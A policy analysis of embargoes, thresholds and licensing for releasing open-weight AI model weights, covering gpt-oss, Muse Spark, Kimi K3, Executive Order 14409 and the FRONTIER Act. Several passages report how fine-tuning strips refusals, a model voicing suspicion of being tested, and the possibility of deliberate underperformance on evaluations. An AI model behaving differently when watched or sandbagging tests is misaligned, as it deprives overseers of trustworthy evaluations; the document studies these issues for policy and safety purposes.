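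1. The probability density of the defenders finishing at exactly time t is μe^(−μt).
2. The probability that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λS·t).
3. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to τ gives μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λS) is the defenders' chance of beating the attackers if the developer never publishes. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one group finishes before publication.

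In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need about five months on average, and λS is 0.95. An eleven-day window gives defenders about a 7 per cent chance of a head start, and a 264-day window about 66 per cent. Waiting longer adds little, because even an endless window gives only 72 per cent. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers fast (λS = 4), a full year gives 11 per cent, and waiting longer hardly helps.

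These percentages are calculated from assumed rates and the intervals in the Kimi K3 and GPT-2 releases, so they are not findings about either model. Neither release had a defender-first window. Moonshot AI opened hosted access to everyone at once, and OpenAI's delay was not meant to give anyone time to patch software.

In the formula, the value of a short window depends far more on the defenders' speed than on the attackers'. Over eleven days, if λS were 3 instead of 0.95, the defenders' chance would still be about 7 per cent. If λS stayed at 0.95 but defenders needed only eleven days on average, their chance would rise to 62 per cent. A developer planning a short embargo would therefore do better to pay for patching than to add another week.

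Even 7 per cent is probably too high for an eleven-day window. The formula assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate, so they could finish on the first day, but real patches take time to write, test and install. The formula also describes a single representative deployment, so it misses the possibility that one hospital may be safe by the deadline while many others are still exposed. Commey also leaves out failed patches and leaks of the model by selected defenders.

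Delay also postpones the harms of publication. Commey's full model also counts the benefits of openness, misuse by opportunists, and the permanent loss of control after publication. In the baseline, the best window is 1.72 years, slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards and much better than permanent control. The chance of a head start rises only from 70 per cent after one year to 72 per cent after 1.72 years, so most of the benefit of the extra months must come from postponing harm. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. If the head start were the only benefit of delay, and delay had any drawback, the best window would shrink towards zero as attackers got faster.

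### Whether a model becomes safer with age

Security researchers already use delays of this kind. They often tell a program's maker about a flaw before publishing the details, so that the maker has time to write a patch. Commey compares the defender-first window to this delay, citing work by Arora, Telang and Xu on how long it should be to benefit society most. OpenAI and Thinking Machines draw the same parallel.

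The comparison no longer holds after publication. A known flaw is much less useful to attackers once users have installed the patch, but a model that can find flaws can also search software written after its release, so one round of patching does not make the model harmless.

For this reason, critics object that a dangerous capability is still dangerous after a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers lose control of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, considers open-weight frontier models unsafe whatever the developer does. Axios notes that closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, see a risk of regulatory capture,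 where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. These concerns are a reason to examine Amodei's argument carefully, but he is right that developers lose control of open-weight models.

Thinking Machines replies that the risk of publishing the same weights can fall over time, as defenders fix old flaws and learn to detect new attacks, and as other open models reach the same level. A model that would have been dangerous to publish in April may add little risk by December. This reply is strongest where defenders use the delay to improve and can keep using comparable models after publication.

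The case for an embargo is weaker for biology, where a model's dangerous knowledge stays useful to an attacker and there is no software to patch. Some outside defences can still improve. OpenAI suggested better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and health systems that detect outbreaks sooner. These defences take much longer than eleven days to build, so the length of an embargo on a model with dangerous biological abilities would have to depend on progress in them, and it might last for years.

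A model can also become more dangerous with age, because people can improve it after publication. OpenAI said that malicious users could fine-tune an open model to increase its harmful capabilities, and argued that tests before release should cover a reasonable range of such changes. Test results become outdated as the methods for making these changes improve, so a developer that publishes a model after a year should repeat its tests with newer methods, even though the weights are the same.

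### The cost to people who need the weights

Customers who are content with hosted access can use the model from the first day, but those who need to run it themselves must wait for the weights. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure.

How strong this objection is depends on how long the embargo lasts. A security team can usually carry on with an older open model for eleven days. Waiting a year would be a serious loss if no rival published a comparable model. Where open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking in mid-2026, the team would probably have switched to a competitor's model long before the year was up. The embargo would then harm the team less, but it would also do little to hold back attackers,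 who could switch as well.

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Brooks objects to a more lasting delay. Brooks argued that by August 2025 American companies were settling into a pattern of publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones behind paywalls. OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, and released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. Meta had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. If open models always lag, every business and public agency that needs the best AI has to rent it from a few large firms, without being able to inspect it properly or adapt it freely, which Brooks called "digital feudalism".

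Brooks accepted that people can modify open models and that developers may be unable to withdraw them, and did not claim that the models are harmless. But Brooks argued that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict a general-purpose technology, and that their evidence should meet a minimum level of confidence. Brooks also pointed to defences other than control of the model: banks can block payments, security companies can fix flaws, and sellers of dangerous materials can check their customers.

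Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but the evidence has changed since then. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. This supports delaying the weights of a model with similar hacking abilities. It does not justify keeping every open model behind the frontier, including those that are good at law or translation but poor at hacking.

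Brooks would accept rules that require frontier developers to have outsiders test a model before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document the reasons for their decision. These rules fit well with a short embargo, which gives outside testers time to work, but not with a standing rule that open models must remain a generation behind.

### Scheduled releases in return for antitrust protection

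The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer (October 2026), proposes a way to make promises of open release binding. American laboratories that want legal protection to cooperate on security would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

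They want the protection of an antitrust safe harbour. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, and AI companies worry that working together against theft and distillation could break it. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms directly. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing safe harbours offer only partial protection, at least for agreements to slow AI development.

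The Manhattan Institute paper calls for open releases in return because American ones are currently voluntary and irregular, so developers who need to plan ahead choose Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. The leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. That fear has some basis, since the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

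The plan addresses the weakness in xAI's pledge because a laboratory that failed to publish could lose its legal protection. The commitment would still bind only laboratories that chose to claim the safe harbour, so Congress would have to make the protection worth more to them than the sales they might lose by publishing.

A publication schedule can also conflict with a safety test. If a model fails its evaluation shortly before the due date, the laboratory should not publish it, and users who planned around the date lose out. A laboratory that would rather keep its models closed might welcome a failure if it kept its antitrust protection anyway. One solution would be to require the laboratory to publish a weaker model that passes.

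The authors acknowledge that there is limited room for such releases. Each model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and of limited use to anyone trying to copy the laboratory's best work. The delay would also have to be fairly short, because an American laboratory that published its flagship model a year late would usually be offering a weaker model than developers could already download from its Chinese rivals.

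## Measuring whether a model is above the threshold

A laboratory can choose which of its own models to delay, but a law that covers every developer needs a rule for deciding which models are powerful enough to restrict. Five measures are available, and a developer learns its result on each at a different time.

| Measure | What it captures | When the developer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations in training | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards |
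| Parameters | The number of weights in the model | When designing the model |
| Rank on public tests | The model's position among its rivals | After training, until the next rival appears |
| Dangerous capability | How much the model could help someone cause severe harm | After specialised tests, late in development |
| Marginal risk | What the release adds to existing models | Only at the time of release |

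### Compute and size

Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before spending any money on training. The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing each token takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Only active parameters count because, while a dense model uses all its parameters for every token, a sparse model such as Kimi K3 leaves most of its expert sub-networks idle for any one token.

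Two hypothetical models show how much this matters.

| | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 500 billion | 2 trillion |
| Active parameters | 500 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 34 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Operations | 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ | 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ |

The sparse model has four times as many parameters, but training it takes less than a tenth as much computation. A threshold of one trillion parameters would therefore cover only the sparse model, while a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover only the dense one. Parameter count mainly indicates how much memory a model needs, and compute indicates how much work went into training it, but neither directly measures what the model can do.

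Large open-weight models are now often sparse. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By the formula, a model with 42 billion active parameters would need about 40 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 400 trillion to reach 10²⁶. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need about 16 trillion and 160 trillion.

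The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, but a model with systemic risk loses that exemption whatever its licence, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* explains. The dense model above would lose the exemption, while the sparse one could keep it unless regulators found systemic risk on other grounds. California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers disclose how they manage risk, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which the dense model also just exceeds. Exceeding either threshold does not bar anyone from publishing a model's weights.

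Developers can get below a compute threshold without making a model much less capable. The dense model would fall below 10²⁶ if its developer left out one trillion of the 34 trillion training tokens. Distillation lowers the count far more, because the formula excludes the operations used to train the stronger model. A regulator can't check the developer's figure from the published weights, which show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens.

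Compute also becomes a worse guide as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* therefore recommends that compute set "a floor, not a ceiling". A very large training run would be enough to put a model in a stricter class, but a small one would not prove that it belongs in a looser one.

The parameter count is easier to check, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters. But developers can easily reduce it by training a smaller model for longer or distilling a large one. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in 2025 were about 400 times as large as others. Size can separate models that far apart, but it is little help in distinguishing two models of similar size. A rule that applied above either a compute threshold or a size threshold would cover both hypothetical models.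 China's draft export licence for weights similarly uses three tests instead of one.

### Rank on public tests

A threshold based on rank, such as one that covers the ten best models, never needs updating. But it always covers ten models, even if none of them is dangerous. It also stops covering a dangerous model once ten others have overtaken it, although the model itself hasn't changed.

A model's rank also depends on the test. In Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test, against 85 for Kimi K3, but beat it on a test of choosing and using tools, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). A regulator would have to decide which tests to count and how much weight to give each, and developers would lobby over the choice.

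Developers already manipulate public tests to look better. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores, while the released version did worse. If a high rank brought restrictions, developers would instead have an incentive to rank low, and could submit a weakened version or not submit the model at all. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it had published no performance data for Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it keeps closed. A secret test, such as the classified benchmark in the United States, is harder to train for.

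More fundamentally, tests of general ability do not measure danger. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its model Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined index of general ability. Özcan and colleagues rightly present this as an example of inconsistent standards, but the comparison can't show whether R1 was equally dangerous, because the index was not a weapons test and Anthropic had not disclosed its thresholds.

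### Tests of dangerous capability

The alternative is to test directly for the abilities that worry people. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would contribute to particular scenarios that could end in catastrophe. OpenAI similarly rates a model's biology capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

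Nobody can test this by letting novices build a weapon, so developers use substitutes, such as asking the model to find a mistake in a laboratory procedure or to answer questions that normally require years of practical experience. A high score is good evidence that the model knows something useful to an attacker, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety because the tester may have asked the wrong questions or used the model badly. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

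A developer that wants a low score can easily get one by giving the model few attempts or poor tools, or by counting refusals as failures. The model may also behave differently in a test. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, the original Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion of being tested in 19.8 per cent of samples from public tests, but in only 2.0 per cent from Meta's internal ones. Meta found almost no such remarks in its tests of dangerous capability, and little evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose. Meta acknowledged that behavioural tests alone can't rule out a model strategic enough to make its results look credible.

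A host can tolerate a somewhat dangerous model because its filters and monitoring reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers of open-weight models should set lower thresholds. They would add early-warning "yellow lines" below the "red lines" that mark unacceptable outcomes, and adjust the margin according to who might attack, where people will use the model and how well society could cope. They also note that there are no agreed thresholds specifically for open-weight models yet.

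### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would alter it

Removing an open model's refusals can be cheap. *MAIAM* cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A useful test therefore has to include the changes a hostile user could make.

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assessed whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also assessed whether publishing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

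*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI's researchers played the role of an attacker who knew how to train models and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for successful answers.

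They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and trained it on public and internal biology questions. It also had o3, another of its models, insert errors into laboratory procedures for gpt-oss to find. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered one scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

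OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability in biology, so it compared the altered gpt-oss with o3. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The two models were about equal on average across four further tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

The hacking results were much weaker. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 competition challenges, in which contestants break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. The training made little difference on the professional-level challenges they had held back for testing. No version of gpt-oss outscored o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which training on hacking challenges did not fix.

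Repeated attempts might still help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but would probably attract attention doing so on someone else's live network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either area, and the company published the weights. This was a far better basis for the decision than a test of refusals, because the researchers carried out an attack that an outsider might attempt, with a generous budget, and reported what the altered model could do once the attack had worked.

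The test by Wallace and colleagues still fell short of a true worst case. They acknowledge that their scaffolding was simple, although other researchers had got better results from systems in which a model plans an attack and delegates parts of it. Their training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not restore the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Halving the amount of some other biology data had made no visible difference to the model's scores.

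The conclusion also depends on the judgement that o3 was below the threshold. If OpenAI had set that threshold too high, the same error would affect its assessment of gpt-oss.

### Meta's decisions on Muse Spark

Meta reached a different result with the original Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026 in its own Meta AI service. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. After adding safeguards, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and approved the launch.

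Those safeguards included refusals, detection of persistent malicious users and monitoring of suspicious activity over long periods. Detection and monitoring work only while Meta hosts the model, and OpenAI's researchers removed refusals from gpt-oss. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning, reasoning that users did not have the weights. Its assessment therefore supported hosted access but not publication of the weights. By Meta's own standard, Muse Spark in its April form was unsuitable for open release, because a download would have restored much of the risk the safeguards had removed.

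A general ranking would not have shown this. Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges in a hacking test on which Anthropic had reported 93 per cent for Opus 4.6, and Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk "moderate or lower". The model was well behind the leaders in hacking but above Meta's threshold in another dangerous field.

In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again found that the new version reached "high risk" before safeguards. Three months later, Meta published Muse Spark Open. Arab 48, citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta based it on version 1.2 and gave it further safety training for use outside the company's controls. Muse Wonder stayed closed. Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

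Meta says it applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases, but the same standard can require very different safeguards. To meet the April standard as a downloadable model, Muse Spark Open would have to lack the dangerous ability even after an attacker retrained it. Otherwise, Meta would have to argue that the release added little to what people could already download.

### Risk compared with existing models

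That argument uses marginal risk as the threshold, which can give a different result from testing the model alone. Meta's April report compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the steps that attackers find hardest. The best open model scored 56.3 on the biological steps and Muse Spark scored 50.0. Both scored 92.0 on carrying out an attack. Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on the chemical steps.

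Based on Meta's rating, Muse Spark would be above a threshold for dangerous capability. It might be below a threshold for marginal risk in biology, since an open model already did as well, but this would be less likely in chemistry. These scores are for the model as Meta trained it, so altered versions might compare differently.

On the SecureBio tests, OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. But OpenAI had fine-tuned only its own model. An attacker could have improved R1 too, so the real gap was probably smaller. Fine-tuning every rival in the same way would have made the comparison fairer but would have cost several times as much.

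A developer can influence the result in its favour by choosing the baseline. Comparing a new open model with the best hosted one makes the added risk look small, but ignores the monitoring that users of the hosted model face. Comparing the new model only with weak open models makes the risk look large. A developer can also wait for a competitor to publish something similar, which lowers the measured risk without making its own model safer.

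Because small increases add up from one release to the next, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering the absolute level of capability as well as marginal risk. A regulator could set a fixed capability limit that applies regardless of how a model compares with others, and judge models below it by their marginal risk. The difficult cases would be models above the limit when equally capable models are already public, because refusing release would then protect very little.

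### Two schemes with more than one threshold

A single threshold allows only two answers. Two proposals would match several levels of access to several levels of risk.

| Proposal | Level | Which models | Who can get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Open download | Those that a credible standard rates as low risk | Anyone |
| Özcan and colleagues | Restricted access | Those above a safety threshold but with clear scientific benefits | Verified researchers, while others may use the model in a closed test environment |
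| Özcan and colleagues | No release | Those that cannot be released safely | Nobody outside the developer |
| *MAIAM* | AI for Learning | Those with deliberately limited ability | Anyone |
| *MAIAM* | AI for Exploration | Those with substantial ability, below the frontier | Anyone or approved users, depending on ability |
| *MAIAM* | Full-Scale Frontier AI | Those at or near the frontier | Nobody by public download |

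Özcan and colleagues take their middle level from medicine, where researchers apply for access to genetic and health records and must keep them secure. They leave government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. This is sensible because an institute can revise a test faster than a legislature can revise a law, but it means the proposal doesn't yet determine which level a given model belongs to. A verified researcher can also leak a downloaded model, as someone did with LLaMA in 2023. The closed test environment is safer against leaks because the weights never leave it.

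*MAIAM* has a more explicit procedure. It rates each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. It proposes that an independent body certify the ratings, because self-rating has no outside check and laws are slow to change.

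Taking the highest rating is cautious, but it means that a single rating that is too high can put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose a model belongs in tier 2 on all four axes, and each rating independently has a 10 per cent chance of being too high. The chance that at least one rating is too high, putting the model in tier 3, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

The autonomy rating is also hard to apply to weights. *MAIAM* rates a system that only answers prompts as level 0 and one that acts for long periods with delegated authority as level 3, which pushes it towards the top tier. The same weights can support either kind of system, depending on the scaffolding. A regulator who rates the model as published will underestimate what users can build with it, but rating the most autonomous system anyone could build with it will put many ordinary models in the top tier.

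The safety rules raise a similar problem. If a developer has not shown that a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or temporarily moves up a tier. OpenAI's researchers removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, so it would fail that test, as would most open models that rely on refusals. A strict reading of the rule would leave few middle-tier models with open weights, although *MAIAM* says some should have them. A regulator could avoid this by testing what an altered model can do, as OpenAI did, instead of whether its safeguards survive.

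## How a release licence works and where United States law stands

Under a licensing law, a developer whose model is above the threshold may not publish the weights until a public authority agrees. The United States has no such law. It has a voluntary review that excludes open-weight models. Bills in Congress would let the government stop a release but would not require developers to ask permission first.

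### From application to decision

The developer applies once it has trained and tested the model, while it still holds the only copies of the weights. It is less clear who should apply when a company fine-tunes a model that someone else has published. The authority would spend most of its time on harmless models if every modified version needed a licence, but without any such requirement a developer could get approval for a weak version and leave a partner to finish the training. A workable rule would probably require a new application only when the further training is large or concerns a dangerous field.

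The authority needs to know what the model can do after a hostile user has retrained it, as OpenAI tested for gpt-oss, and what scaffolding the testers used. It also needs a comparison with models that are already public. The developer should also file a hash of the weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code, so anyone could check that the developer published the version it had tested. Meta's use of unreleased Llama 4 versions on public tests is a reason to insist on this.

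A government centre such as CAISI can use classified knowledge about weapons and attacks to evaluate the evidence, but it would need many more specialists. Private evaluators add capacity, but if developers choose and pay them, an evaluator that often finds problems may lose clients. The authority could avoid this by choosing the evaluator and billing the developer.

The law also has to specify what happens when the authority misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, an overworked office will let through models that nobody has examined, but if it counts as refusal, the office can block a model without giving a reason. Allowing one extension, with written reasons, would limit both problems.

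The authority can approve the release, refuse it, postpone it or attach conditions. NTIA's *Recommendations*, a 2024 report from the US government's telecommunications agency, describes restrictions ranging from a ban on all public access, even through an API, to a ban only on downloads of the weights. Conditions are useful if the developer can meet them before publication, for instance by waiting until software makers have patched the flaws the model found. Conditions on what users may do with the weights afterwards are much harder to enforce.

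A developer that is refused a licence can ask for a hearing and then go to court, and if it wins, it has lost only time. Someone who objects to an approval has no comparable remedy, because people will have downloaded the weights long before a court rules. The authority should therefore hear objections before it decides, or leave a week or two between approval and publication.

Some officials in the Trump administration compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration works until the regulator approves something by mistake. The FDA can withdraw a drug, and patients' supplies soon run out. After a wrong approval of weights, the authority can order model-sharing sites to delete the files, warn likely targets, refuse the next version and punish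 a developer that filed misleading evidence, but people who already have the weights keep them.

An authority that takes this seriously will refuse many safe models. If wrongly approving a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a safe one, refusal leads to less expected harm whenever the model has more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2 per cent) of being dangerous. The ratio of 50 is only an example, but current tests can rarely establish that the chance is so low. The calculation also assumes that refusal keeps the ability away from attackers. If an equally capable foreign model will appear in three months, most of the harm will happen anyway, and the case for refusing is much weaker.

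### The voluntary review of 2026

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body. A year later, NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor them and keep the option of restricting later models.

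NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. Restrictions work best during that time. If the runway for hacking is the four to seven months that AISI measured in mid-2026, Congress is unlikely to pass a law within it, so an authority would need its powers in advance.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It orders a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.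 The same section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

A draft that Trump declined to sign in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. For a closed developer four to seven months ahead of its open rivals, a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day review between two-fifths and three-quarters.

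The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the review could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that is dangerous only in biology could also fall outside the review. The government would also collect sensitive details about models and security flaws in one place, which spies and criminals might attack.

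On 4 August, White House officials told American companies that the framework would not subject Chinese open-weight models to testing, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. That wording would still allow a review of an American open-weight model before release, but Axios describes a process in which companies submit closed models.

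A practical reason for the exemption is that a voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which is of little use to Chinese developers. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Even so, it is odd that the government reviews hosted models, which their developers can still correct, but not open releases, which nobody can take back. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls bans on open models a terrible idea but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from risk requirements. That is right for American models, because the government can enforce requirements on their developers. The exemption changes little for Chinese models, and CAISI can test them after publication, as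 it did with Kimi K3. Reviews of closed models also give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do.

It is debatable how voluntary the review is. The government approved the customers for a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April 2026 together amount to a licensing regime. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's hosted models. The order's disclaimer did not prevent this, because it limits only what its own section authorises, and Commerce relied on a different law.

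Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times. Such a review would be a release licence only if developers also needed government approval to publish.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

Two proposals from 2026 would give the government legal power to stop a release. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bipartisan bill led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic has circulated the other proposal among lawmakers.

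| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Size of the risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Much the same |
| Evidence | A written finding of imminent risk, or a preliminary determination for the first 45 days | Enough to persuade the judge that the threat is imminent |
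| Role of the federal court in Washington, D.C. | Reviews the order after it becomes final | Decides before any suspension |
| Outside evaluators | Must refer an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours | Must do the same |

Neither proposal creates a release licence. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each model's abilities and risks before or when they deploy it. A developer could therefore publish the report and the weights at the same time, and Commerce could prevent the release only if it learned of the danger earlier.

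It would most likely hear from an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator that Commerce licenses. But the bill requires only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire one. A younger company could publish a model above the compute threshold without an evaluator examining it. If the aim is to catch dangerous open releases, the duty to hire an evaluator should depend on the model's abilities and on whether the developer will publish the weights, since revenue has little to do with either.

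The verifiers would have to be independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had approved proved inadequately protected. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing their licences would be the main penalty for careless work. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator might still judge a client leniently to keep its business.

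The FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as a separate step, listing it as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new risk assessment. A developer that launched a hosted model in March and published the weights in June could not always rely on its March report. Commerce could also apply an order only to particular "channels of access", so it could forbid the download and leave the API open.

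An order would move through the following steps:

1. The Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent for this.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
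4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer can challenge a final order in court, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. An order could so keep weights private for up to 135 days (about four and a half months) before its first renewal. In mid-2026, that is long enough for an open model with comparable hacking skills to appear elsewhere. At each renewal, Commerce would have to consider whether the order was still preventing anything.

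The two proposals differ most in whether a release can go ahead while it is disputed. A FRONTIER Act order stops the release first and lets the developer object afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the release stays lawful until a judge acts. Waiting a few days for a court order may be tolerable for a hosted model, because a later order can still switch it off. With open weights, a developer that heard of the request for an order could upload the files before the hearing. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the draft could still work, but only if Commerce knew about the release in time. The FRONTIER Act's warning step also gives a developer time to upload the files, so Commerce would probably have to skip it for a developer that was about to publish.

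Once the weights are published, a FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was acting alone. This limit is sensible, but it means the order has to come before publication to do much good.

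The bill's definitions could also lead to an argument about marginal risk. Help with a weapon counts towards a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", so a developer might argue that Kimi K3 already offers the same help to anyone. Another clause weakens that defence by excusing dangerous information only if people can find it somewhere other than in an AI model. Developers therefore seem unable to cite one another's releases to excuse dangerous information, but it is less clear whether they could do so for practical help, such as help carrying out an attack.

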